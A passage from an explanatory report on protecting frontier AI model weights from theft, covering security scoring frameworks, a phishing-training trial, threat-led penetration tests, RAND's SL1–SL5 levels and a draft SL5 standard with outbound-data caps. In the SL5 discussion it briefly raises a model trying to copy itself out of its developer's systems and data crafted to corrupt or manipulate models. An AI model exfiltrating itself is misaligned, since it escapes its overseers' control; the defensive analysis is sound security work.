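An organisation earns points in each component by meeting the conditions for successive levels. If *I*, *D* and *T* are the percentages of available points it earns for intelligence, defensive measures and testing, its total score is

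0.35*I* + 0.40*D* + 0.25*T*.

MITRE CTID's *Measure Threat Informed Defense* states that this formula reflects its developers' "best engineering judgment" and that organisations should adapt it to their needs. INFORM also gives each component and dimension one of five maturity labels, from "Initial" to "Optimized", and suggests improvements by comparing their likely benefit with the effort required.

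Under these scoring weights, a company with full marks for intelligence and defensive measures would score 75 out of 100 even if it earned no points for testing. An AI developer could therefore get a respectable score without ever having anyone test whether its model weights can be stolen. MITRE CTID's *Moving Forward* recommends working on intelligence and defensive measures first, because a company needs something to test. That makes sense for a beginner, but a developer that already holds valuable model weights may find its worst gaps faster by testing early.

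MITRE CTID's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* lists all seven intelligence questions. They cover matters such as how recent the reports are, how often staff use them, and how strongly they influence decisions, but none covers whether earlier intelligence turned out to be right. A company could therefore earn full marks by acting quickly on detailed but mistaken forecasts about its attackers. In the earlier example of four paths to a developer's weights, however, the benefit of intelligence depended on how often it was right.

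Organisations also score themselves by ticking boxes, so a regulator should not treat the result as independent evidence. MITRE CTID's *Conclusion* to the guide describes the model as a hypothesis to revise as users gather evidence. The companies that helped build the model were AttackIQ, Fortinet, HCA Healthcare, Infineon and Lloyds Banking Group, none of which is a frontier AI developer.

MITRE CTID's *Getting Started with Threat-Informed Defense*, written for the 2024 model, advises organisations to have a working basic security programme before they adopt threat-informed defence. It notes that such programmes usually come from compliance frameworks, including SOC 2 and the payment-card standard. The worked example for INFORM also uses an imaginary company that already meets its industry's minimum standard. AI developers have little reason to skip a compliance baseline, since even CTID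 starts from one.

### From better intelligence to fewer thefts

Greenback's experience suggests that a large company can set up an intelligence team and get its security analysts to use the results, but that managers elsewhere in the company may ignore warnings unless they are responsible for what happens next. This probably applies to AI developers too, since their research managers also have to choose between security work and research.

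It is much less certain whether intelligence reduces the number or cost of successful attacks. Jin, Kim and colleagues note in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* that few empirical studies have examined how effectively threat data mitigates attacks. The feed studies measure the data, not the security of the customers who use it, and INFORM measures activities. The feed studies, INFORM and the Greenback account all lack a comparison between thefts at companies that use intelligence and thefts at similar companies that do not.

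Greenback could have run a fairer test by giving the new service first to a random half of its business units, then comparing how quickly each half fixed dangerous vulnerabilities and noticed intruders. It would also have had to make managers in both halves responsible for their own risks, to separate the effect of intelligence from that of accountability.

Measuring the effect on actual breaches would take far more organisations. Suppose 10% of companies suffer a serious breach each year and threat intelligence reduces this to 5%. By the usual statistical standards, a randomised trial would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. There are far too few frontier AI developers for such a trial.

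Developers can still test the quality of their own intelligence. At the start of each quarter, analysts could write down how likely particular groups are to use particular methods against AI companies, then compare these forecasts with the attacks that they and other developers detect. They could also record how long it takes to change the defences after each warning. The comparison would miss undetected attacks, but after a few years a developer would at least know whether its analysts' forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based on a list of the most common attack methods.

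## What experiments and simulated attacks show

Running a randomised trial across whole companies is not feasible, but a single large organisation has enough staff to test one control. Phishing training is a good candidate because many organisations provide it. The US health department recommends yearly security training and monthly simulated phishing emails for all medium-sized and large health-care organisations, and SC Media reports that cyber insurance often requires phishing training. Auditors also like it because software records exactly who has completed a course.

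### A trial of phishing training

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital system sent every employee a simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in all. Anyone who clicked the link failed.

The hospital had randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, people who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, the link opened a training page with either written tips or an interactive exercise, which was either generic or tailored to the email the person had just fallen for.

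Training lowered the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group. Failure rates varied far more by email, from under 2% for a message about a password to 31% for one about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to how many people the vacation email fooled: 31.0% of the control group and an average of 30.8% across the trained groups. By the eighth month, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

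A phishing attacker needs only one person to click. Suppose an attacker emails 20 engineers at an AI developer, and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training lowers each engineer's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one click falls only to 82%.

One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the material. They closed more than half of the training pages within 10 seconds and completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who were shown one but didn't finish it, though people who finish exercises may be more careful anyway. Making everyone finish might not help, because among staff who got the written tips, each additional completed session was associated with a higher risk of failing again.

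Ho and colleagues also looked at the hospital's compulsory yearly security course. Staff who had taken it within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue for it. In an average month, 84% of employees were up to date. An auditor could easily have confirmed that figure, but it did not indicate who would click. This part of the study was not randomised, and it compared recent training with older training, so it can't rule out that the first course someone takes has a lasting benefit.

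The trial covered one hospital and counted only clicks. Training may also teach staff to report suspicious messages sooner, which would give defenders more time. But Ho and colleagues cite an earlier trial of about 14,000 corporate employees that found no benefit from the same kind of training and some signs of harm. An AI developer would probably do better to make clicks less dangerous. Hardware keys, for example, would protect engineers who fall for a fake login page, though not those whose click installs malicious software.

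### Why forced password changes took so long to disappear

For many years, organisations made staff change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would soon stop working. In 2017, NIST advised against this. NIST explains that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will have to replace them soon, and often make only a small change, such as increasing a number. An attacker who has the old password can try the same small changes.

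NIST kept one exception. An organisation must force a password change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password, so the requirement now depends on what attackers have done rather than on a fixed schedule. If an AI developer learned from an intelligence report that an engineer's password was for sale, it would have to reset the password immediately, and an auditor could check that it had.

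In 2020, three years after NIST advised against requiring regular password changes, the tax standard that Stevens and colleagues audited still required them. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals still believed it recommended them. By then, NIST had drafted a stricter rule. The draft, which TechSpot described, changed "should not" in the 2017 text to "shall not", turning the advice into a prohibition. The final version, published in 2025, kept the prohibition.

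NIST corrected its own standard, but it took eight years to go from advising against the old rule to banning it, and the correction did not automatically reach the documents that had copied the rule. Managers also have little reason to drop a required control, because they will have to explain that decision if a breach follows, whereas nobody will blame them for keeping a useless one. Phishing training also has a multibillion-dollar industry selling it. A security standard for AI developers could make such rules easier to remove by stating the evidence and a review date for each control.

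### How a threat-led penetration test works

Trials like the one in San Diego test one control at a time, but an intruder has to get past a combination of them. A threat-led penetration test is a simulated attack on live systems, planned using intelligence about the attackers the organisation faces. Ordinary penetration tests often look for technical flaws in a single system, while a threat-led test also covers the staff and procedures that are supposed to catch an intruder.

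Financial supervisors have done most to develop the method. British regulators have used their version, CBEST, since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Union has a similar framework called TIBER-EU, and has since written its method into law under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). A test under these rules goes roughly as follows:

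1. The bank or other financial firm chooses which critical functions to test. A small team of trusted staff, the control team, manages the test from inside. The financial authority appoints test managers, who review the plans and can challenge them.
2. An outside intelligence provider spends about four weeks investigating which attackers are likely to target the firm, how they might go about it, and what parts of the firm they could attack.
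3. The testers turn the intelligence report into attack scenarios, with agreed targets that they must try to reach.
4. The testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. The firm's defenders do not know about the test, because they would be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access, with the authority's agreement, so that they can try the later stages.
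5. The testers and defenders each write a report, replay the attack together, and discuss or try out other ways it could have gone.
6. The firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the test managers help its supervisors interpret the findings.

At an AI developer, the test would cover the weight store and the training cluster. The agreed target could be a dummy file the size of a model, stored under the same protection as the real weights, so that the testers never have to handle the real ones. The Commission warns that testing live systems can cause crashes and lose or alter data, which a developer would want to avoid during a long training run. The developer could test the weight store live and try the more disruptive attacks on a small copy of the cluster.

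The European rules also make it harder for a company to arrange an easy test. The intelligence provider must be external, the authority checks the choice of provider and testers, and a firm that uses its own staff as testers must use external testers for every third test. British regulators strongly encourage firms to change providers between tests and say they will look closely at any firm that has not.

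### What the British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes ten weaknesses that testers exploited in 13 assessments. Six of the ten are failures of basic hygiene, meaning precautions that a company should take whoever its attackers are:

- systems with missing security updates or inconsistent settings
- poor encryption of stored data
- weak passwords, or passwords stored insecurely
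- accounts with more access than they need
- staff keeping login details in spreadsheets or open shared folders
- helpdesks that do little or nothing to check who is asking for help

The other four are poorly tuned detection, inadequate monitoring of network traffic, too little separation between parts of the network, and staff who fall for deception. Which weaknesses count as basic is partly a matter of judgement, and some security teams would include network separation. The regulators linked all ten weaknesses to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide. The framework's entries are so broad that almost any weakness would fit one, which makes these links less damning than they sound.

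Simulated attacks found basic security failures at banks and insurers, which is surprising because these firms have large security budgets and close supervision. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* likewise stresses poor updating and weak login controls at some of the world's most regulated institutions. The attacks showed that these precautions were not working, even though nearly all of them would have been on a checklist.

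The firms also assessed their own threat intelligence and scored above the targets in all four areas. They scored lowest on planning, which includes deciding what they need to know. Despite these scores, testers could evidently still exploit weak passwords and missing updates. Greenback, the finance company in the earlier case study, also had an active intelligence team and unpatched systems.

The list probably overstates the importance of basic failures, because testers have no reason to try a difficult method when an easy one works. Once a firm has fixed its passwords and updates, the next test may reveal subtler problems. The regulators also do not say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, so a weakness found at two firms looks the same as one found at all 13.

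The regulators still recommend regular awareness training, despite results like those from San Diego. They may have good reasons. For example, Ho and colleagues did not test whether training makes helpdesk staff more likely to verify a caller's identity. But a threat-led test can show only that deception worked. Only a trial with a control group can show whether more training would have prevented it.

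### Red-team assessments by CISA

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carries out simulated attacks on organisations that ask for them, and occasionally publishes the results without naming the organisation. CISA's *Cybersecurity Advisory* (2023) describes a test of a large infrastructure operator that it said had a "mature cyber posture". The testers moved between several of the operator's sites and reached systems next to its most sensitive ones, but multi-factor login kept them out of one sensitive system. Multi-factor login is in all three of NIST's baselines, so here an ordinary compliance control stopped a skilled team that had already got past many other defences.

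In another assessment, published in November 2024, testers took over a server that manages staff logins and reached a dashboard for industrial equipment (CISA, 2024). CISA's earlier 2024 report on a federal agency is more useful for comparing the two approaches. CISA (2024) found that the agency had too few controls, poor log handling, scattered security teams and slow procedures. The agency also relied on "known-bad" detection, which looks for signs of attacks already seen elsewhere, and this made it harder to notice testers using different techniques.

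That last finding shows the risk of relying on lists of known malicious addresses and files. Defenders also need to know what activity is normal on their own systems. For an AI developer, this means knowing which accounts usually read the weights, from which machines, and how much they copy.

CISA's August 2026 report is its most informative because its team tested two organisations at the same time with similar methods. Nobody at the government organisation noticed the testers. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that defenders at the water organisation isolated the three affected workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

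Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, makes the water organisation sound much less successful. Both accounts are accurate but emphasise different stages of the test. After the defenders stopped the first attack, colleagues who knew about the test gave the testers access to a machine so they could continue. From there, the testers gained full control of the login system and got into sensitive business systems and cloud services. The defenders caught them again at a gateway to the industrial equipment.

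The second stage matters more to an AI developer worried about insiders. A bribed engineer already has a working login and does not need to phish anyone, so detecting phishing quickly would not help much. The developer would depend on the barriers between an ordinary account and the weights.

Many of the failures in the 2026 tests fall under controls that are already in NIST's catalogue. The right-hand column gives the closest match.

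| Failure | Organisation | Closest control in NIST's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| An application still used its default login details | Government | Authenticator management |
| Cloud login keys had no expiry date | Government | Authenticator management |
| Staff could not tell who owned a system that had raised an alert | Government | System component inventory |
| Analysts had no written procedure for escalating alerts | Government | Incident response plan |
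| A password was stored as readable text | Water | Authenticator management |
| Software accounts escaped the access rules that applied to people | Both | Access enforcement |
| Nobody had a process for cancelling stolen login sessions | Both | Authenticator management |

NIST includes all four controls even in its low baseline, so these organisations did not lack detailed requirements. A developer that had actually implemented the low baseline would have avoided much of this.

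The government organisation also had problems beyond the missing control. Its security tools raised alerts about the intrusion, but thousands of false alarms obscured them. Staff looked into one genuine set of alerts, could not work out what the affected system was for, and dismissed it as a false alarm. The organisation also had several security teams using different tools, and none could see what the others saw. An auditor checking for monitoring software and staff to watch it would have found both.

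### Testing as a legal duty

CISA's assessments are voluntary. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) explains that the EU requires threat-led tests for financial institutions that authorities designate. Authorities can exempt firms for which such a complex and risky test is not justified. A firm that completes the process receives an official attestation, much like after an audit.

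DORA therefore combines the two approaches. The law sets the procedure, including the minimum length of the attack, the independence of the intelligence provider, and the duty to plan repairs. Threat intelligence determines the content of the simulated attacks, so they can change from one test to the next without a change in the law. This avoids much of the delay that prolonged forced password changes. An authority can also check whether the attack lasted 12 weeks without judging for itself which foreign intelligence service is most dangerous.

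The arrangement depends on capable people on all sides. The Commission recommends at least two test managers for each test and expects providers to have experience in the financial industry. A regulator copying DORA for AI developers would need staff who understand training clusters well enough to challenge a test plan, and would have to find testers who could attack a cluster without seriously damaging it.

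Even a realistic test may do little for security if the company fixes only the flaws the testers used. If testers reach the weights through one account with excessive access, a developer might correct that account and leave fifty similar ones unchanged. The British regulators warn against such quick fixes and advise firms to look for the underlying cause, involve risk managers and internal auditors, and check that each repair has reduced the risk. The obvious way for an AI developer to check is to have the testers try again.

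It is still unclear how much these tests reduce real breaches. The British regulators have not published a comparison of tested and untested firms, and a fair one would be hard to make because they test the firms that matter most to the financial system. Testers keep finding similar weaknesses, but that does not show that testing fails, because different firms may have them each time. Regulators could provide better evidence by publishing how often firms that return for a second test have fixed what the first one found.

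### What a failed attack leaves open

Outsiders see little of the results of these tests. According to Linklaters, a law firm, British regulators shared CBEST findings only with the participating firms before 2023. They now publish an anonymised summary. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the two organisations assessed in the American tests in 2026 received detailed findings, while the public got a shorter advisory. CISA has published few such advisories and may choose the most instructive cases. Organisations that volunteer for testing may also differ from those that do not, so the advisories cannot show how common any failure is.

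Publishing the full results of a simulated attack would help real attackers, particularly before the AI developer has fixed the flaws. The developer could instead publish a few results that reveal no methods, such as whether the testers reached the dummy weights, how long the defenders took to notice, and whether a second attempt succeeded after the fixes.

Even a complete report would describe an attack by testers who are less dangerous than the strongest real attackers. According to the European rules, testers have limited time and resources and must stay within legal and ethical limits. A state can threaten an engineer's family, break into a supplier that testers have no permission to attack, or wait two years for an opportunity. In the assessment that CISA published in 2023, the testers had a workable plan for reaching a second sensitive system but ran out of time, whereas a foreign intelligence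 service would have continued.

Giving testers an engineer's login at the start makes up for some of this, because they do not have to spend months obtaining one, but it does not make them better at finding unknown flaws or staying undetected for a year.

A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one, because it proves that a way in exists. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that some path to its weights is open, and that a good team has a 50% chance of finding such a path within 12 weeks if one exists. If the team fails, the developer should still think there is a 67% chance that a path is open. A state with several years to search would be much more likely than the testers to find it.

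## How experts have turned threat models into requirements for AI developers

Researchers use structured expert judgement to assess what would stop state attackers that testers cannot imitate. They ask people who know serious attacks well what each kind of attacker can do, then work out which safeguards would be enough. The main example is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

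### How RAND rated attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, government security specialists, prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They resemble the techniques in ATT&CK but also include bribery, armed break-ins and even military takeover. RAND included a vector if its researchers found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for cases that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

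RAND also defined five classes of attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. Each security level is the protection a developer needs against one class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with some expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker | Weeks | $10,000 |
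| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in a standard operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than the other attackers in their class, but they already have access. RAND grouped them together because robust protection against either costs about the same.

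The experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security. Each score combines three judgements: whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND circulated draft scores, collected objections, and held workshops where the experts could debate them. It disregarded opinions that real attacks contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so any one of the 190 scores may reflect just a few opinions.

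The scores then guided which safeguards each level requires. A safeguard against a vector belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company worried only about criminals has no reason to defend against them. Small disagreements about scores can therefore matter a lot. If the experts had given criminal groups a 2 instead of a 1 on one of those eight vectors, the safeguards against it would have moved down to SL3. RAND reduced this effect by revising the levels in further discussions, so the levels do not follow mechanically from the scores.

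### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern products sensibly, which includes installing updates, requiring multi-factor login, limiting access, and logging who uses sensitive files. SL2 applies such fundamentals everywhere. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff use hardware keys for sensitive actions, and the company tracks every copy of the weights. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

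At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker has unexpected access or knows of a flaw that nobody else does. It lets fewer people reach the weights, and those people work through software designed to make copying difficult. Several people must approve sensitive actions, and an elite outside team tests the defences, including those against insiders.

SL4 supplements software with hardware protections at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store, and confidential computing (chip features that protect data during processing) shields weights in use. The company also regularly tries to steal its own weights. At SL5, weights that are not in production use sit on a completely isolated network, everyone who enters the area is supervised, and engineers prove mathematically that key hardware behaves as designed (formal verification). RAND concluded in 2024 that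 no company could yet reach SL5, because some measures still needed development and others would probably need help from national security agencies.

The levels also include existing compliance standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information. SL4 includes the high baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services. Each standard is one item on a much longer list of requirements, so a developer that meets FedRAMP High may still be far from SL4.

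RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, two layers reduce the chance of reaching the weights to 25%, four to about 6%, and eight to 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, a thief only has to steal that account. Auditors should therefore check what the layers have in common as well as how many there are.

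### One unknown flaw and five attackers

An attacker's ability to use a vector such as a zero-day depends on their resources. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the software it affects. Comparing these prices with the attackers' budgets gives a rough idea of who can use one, although the experts considered more than money in their scores.

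An amateur with $1,000 cannot buy the cheapest zero-day and has to look for systems that lack the latest updates. A professional opportunist could spend an entire $10,000 budget on a single zero-day that might not affect any software the developer uses. A criminal group with $1 million can buy a better one or have its ten professionals search for months, but it can't afford the most expensive zero-days. An insider, who falls in the same class as the criminal group, may not need a zero-day.

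With $10 million, a leading state group could buy four zero-days at the top price, and it probably already has some. RAND notes that states use the same tools in many operations, so the extra cost of one more attack is much lower than the market price. In a top-priority operation, $1 billion could in theory buy 400 of the most expensive zero-days, likely more than are for sale. RAND lists access to zero-days at scale as a separate attack vector, and its experts disagreed strongly about how feasible it is.

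A state can also keep a zero-day for a long time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier RAND finding that after an exploit developer discovers a flaw, an average of 6.9 years pass before someone else publicly discloses it. Prompt updates therefore do little against a state, although they stop an amateur. SL3 reduces the amount of software that can reach the weights, which leaves fewer places for a flaw. SL4 adds security staff who can find zero-days themselves, and SL5 has them search for the most dangerous ones before an attacker uses them.

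### Secrets that fit into a conversation

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. These insights are valuable because they save computing power. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

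The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors. Of these, 38 come from the earlier framework, and the six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and learning secrets from former staff. Experts thought that even amateurs could exploit several vectors, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees. Like the British simulated attacks on banks, this suggests that ordinary precautions matter even for a company that worries mainly about attacks by states.

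Researchers need their company's insights every day, so the new levels protect those insights by dividing them into compartments, which limit how much any one person knows, rather than by keeping them on a few guarded servers. At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments and software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff. The fourth encrypts each compartment separately and restricts international travel. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so a researcher who might have combined ideas from two of them no longer knows both. Staff also cannot work remotely on protected insights, and some may have to live on site.

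The advice depended on which experts were asked. Some from conventional computer security questioned whether soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered such measures essential against states. The intelligence experts may know about attacks that the others have never seen. They may also be used to protecting secrets that attract more attention than an AI company's research does now. A company that consulted only one group could design its facilities very differently depending on which group it chose.

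A developer can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims to protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

### A draft standard for the strongest attackers

RAND described its lists as information for security teams, not a complete standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started in March 2025, is trying to write a standard for the top level. Its participants include AI company decision-makers, chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

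Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specially designed chips and staff vetting.

The draft starts from the strongest attacker RAND describes, one with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company close to automating its own research, when rival states would have the most reason to steal its models or sabotage its work. RAND's study covered the theft of weights, so the draft broadens the scope to protect research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of models, against both theft and tampering. Thiergart and colleagues also consider that a model might try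 to copy itself out of the company's systems, but they leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

They used this threat model to write an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. They chose NIST's catalogue because high-security organisations already use it, and because an overlay clearly shows what SL5 adds. For each selected control, they reproduced NIST's text, then added guidance or filled in values that NIST leaves open. For example, the draft includes two-person approval, which is not in NIST's baselines, and requires at least one person from the highest vetting tier to take part in any operation on the weights.

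**Networks.** The developer runs its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network can link several sites, including city offices, if traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device alone would not expose the traffic.

**Weight enclaves** are smaller isolated areas inside that network, each in a single building, for systems that directly handle the weights. Only code that staff have tested and digitally signed can run there, and nobody can write and run code interactively. Experiments designed by AI models run outside the enclaves, in confined spaces with fewer privileges.

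The draft sorts all jobs into five vetting tiers. People in the lowest tier go through basic background checks, repeated every 18 months. The top two tiers add interviews with the employee and with references, and people in the highest tier are screened again every 13 months. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, but a private company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough against a state.

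The rooms follow US rules for buildings that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, generally without windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Wireless devices are forbidden. The systems that process the weights sit in shielded racks, which must reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold, so that an eavesdropper outside learns nothing from them.

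The chips must also protect the weights from the computers that host them, which current commercial products cannot yet fully do.

### From a billion-dollar attacker to a number

The draft's limit on outbound data shows how a judgement about attackers can become a requirement that an auditor can measure. An attacker with 1,000 experts will probably have zero-days, so the developer should assume that the attacker can take over servers in an enclave without setting off an alarm. The attacker would still have to move the weights out of the enclave to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore selected NIST's control on preventing data theft and added a cap on the rate at which data can leave the enclave. Hardware has to enforce the cap, because an attacker who controls the servers could switch off a limit set in software.

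The next step is to decide how long a theft should take. A model of *S* bytes contains 8*S* bits. At a rate of *r* bits per second, the time needed to send it is

*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds.

For a model of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

| Outbound cap | Time to send the whole model |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
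| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A developer can also choose the minimum time a theft should take and calculate the cap from that. If its model takes up two terabytes and the minimum is 180 days, the cap must be about 1 megabit per second. Knowledge of attackers helps in choosing the minimum, which depends partly on how long skilled intruders usually stay undetected. The draft sets no figure.

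An auditor can then test the cap by trying to send data out of the enclave for an hour. At 1 megabit per second, no more than 450 megabytes should arrive. The auditor also has to find every outgoing connection, since ten connections, each with that cap, would let a terabyte out in just over nine days.

A cap also works against thieves who split up the data. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) records that APT28, a Russian state hacking group, has split stolen archives into pieces smaller than one megabyte. A million one-megabyte pieces take as long to pass through a capped connection as a single terabyte file.

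The cap is practical only if a model's normal output is much smaller than the model. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that this might be possible even for servers that answer customers' requests. But the discussion of the online post *text compression can help secure model weights* puts OpenAI's output at about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model, so a cap that allowed this much traffic would delay a thief by only about a day. Someone objected that a thief using all of that traffic would make every customer request fail for 24 hours, which people would notice. To avoid notice, a thief would have to use only spare capacity, and if that were 10% of the total, the theft would take about ten days.

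The SL5 draft mostly avoids this difficulty because its enclaves serve the developer's own research, not the public. A cap of 1 megabit per second lets almost 11 gigabytes out each day, or roughly two billion words. That is enough for human readers, but automated research could need more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or moving systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave.

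RAND's experts argued heatedly about bandwidth limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic has since included bandwidth limits in its security measures, so at least one developer considers some version workable.

Even a well-designed cap has limits. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would need 23 days to get them out instead of 93. The draft also allows staff to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, so a bribed employee might try to carry the weights out. A cap does not prevent somebody from training an imitation on the model's answers. It also does not protect insights, because a page of notes of about five kilobytes passes through in 0.04 seconds.

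### Judging attacks that nobody has seen

RAND had almost no thefts of weights to check its experts' scores against, so even a confident consensus could be wrong. The experts had fairly similar opinions about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but they disagreed about states, supply chains and physical attacks. They agreed least about the strongest attackers, and the requirements meant to stop those attackers are the most expensive. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

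RAND argues that incident records would be misleading because they miss so many skilled intrusions. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public. Most of the 38 attack vectors also have documented uses against other kinds of targets.

There is good reason not to rely only on public incidents, but outsiders can't check what experts say about secret ones. People who have spent their careers countering foreign intelligence services may also overestimate how interested those services are in a particular company. The experts' advice is more convincing where other evidence agrees with it. For example, they overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic infrastructure is important, and breach records and simulated attacks support this.

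Developers can test some of the rest without waiting for a theft. They could give a red team full control of one server, as if the team had used a zero-day, and see how many of the remaining layers it gets through. The Task Force's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme. These would be safe places to run such tests.

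### Meeting the list without stopping the attacker

RAND uses each security level in two senses. SL3 means a system that can probably stop criminal groups and insiders, and also the list of measures that experts think such a system needs at a minimum. A developer that takes every measure on the list might still be unable to stop those attackers.

This gap can widen when people turn a list of security measures into rules. One SL5 measure is "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", although a completely isolated network would have no external connections. In practice, someone will need an exception, and the auditor will check whether the right manager approved it. After a few years of approved exceptions, the network may no longer be isolated, even though the developer has always followed its policy.

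The SL5 draft has a similar problem with incoming data. It requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate their models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do this screening reliably against skilled attackers. An auditor could confirm that a developer had screened every file without learning whether the screening would catch a sophisticated attack.

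RAND anticipated part of this objection, warning that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its own needs, but that companies can follow a very flexible one and still be insecure. Its levels include some tests of whether security measures work, such as the attempts to steal the weights at SL4. A developer that claims to have reached a level should therefore publish which tests it passed and what access and resources the testers had, as well as which measures it has adopted.

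### The cost to research

Strict security slows researchers down. In his talk *Security*, given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the Task Force, said that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that the government's usual way of dividing up information would reduce productivity too much. AI companies also employ many technical staff who are not US citizens, and few of their engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

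The draft deals with some of these problems by letting companies do their own vetting, letting engineers work from secure offices in a city, and requiring less review for experiments outside the enclaves. But every place where staff can use the isolated network must be inside a secure room. Only people in the highest vetting tier can enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, these rules mean a researcher who wants to check an experiment at midnight needs either that vetting or an escort, and cannot be there alone.

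Training a model across several sites may become impossible. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and the cap meant to slow a thief slows the developer's own transfers just as much. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day, but describe this as speculative and ask for other ideas.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far developers should reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts this number to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software interfaces offer a compromise by letting more people work with a model without being able to copy it.

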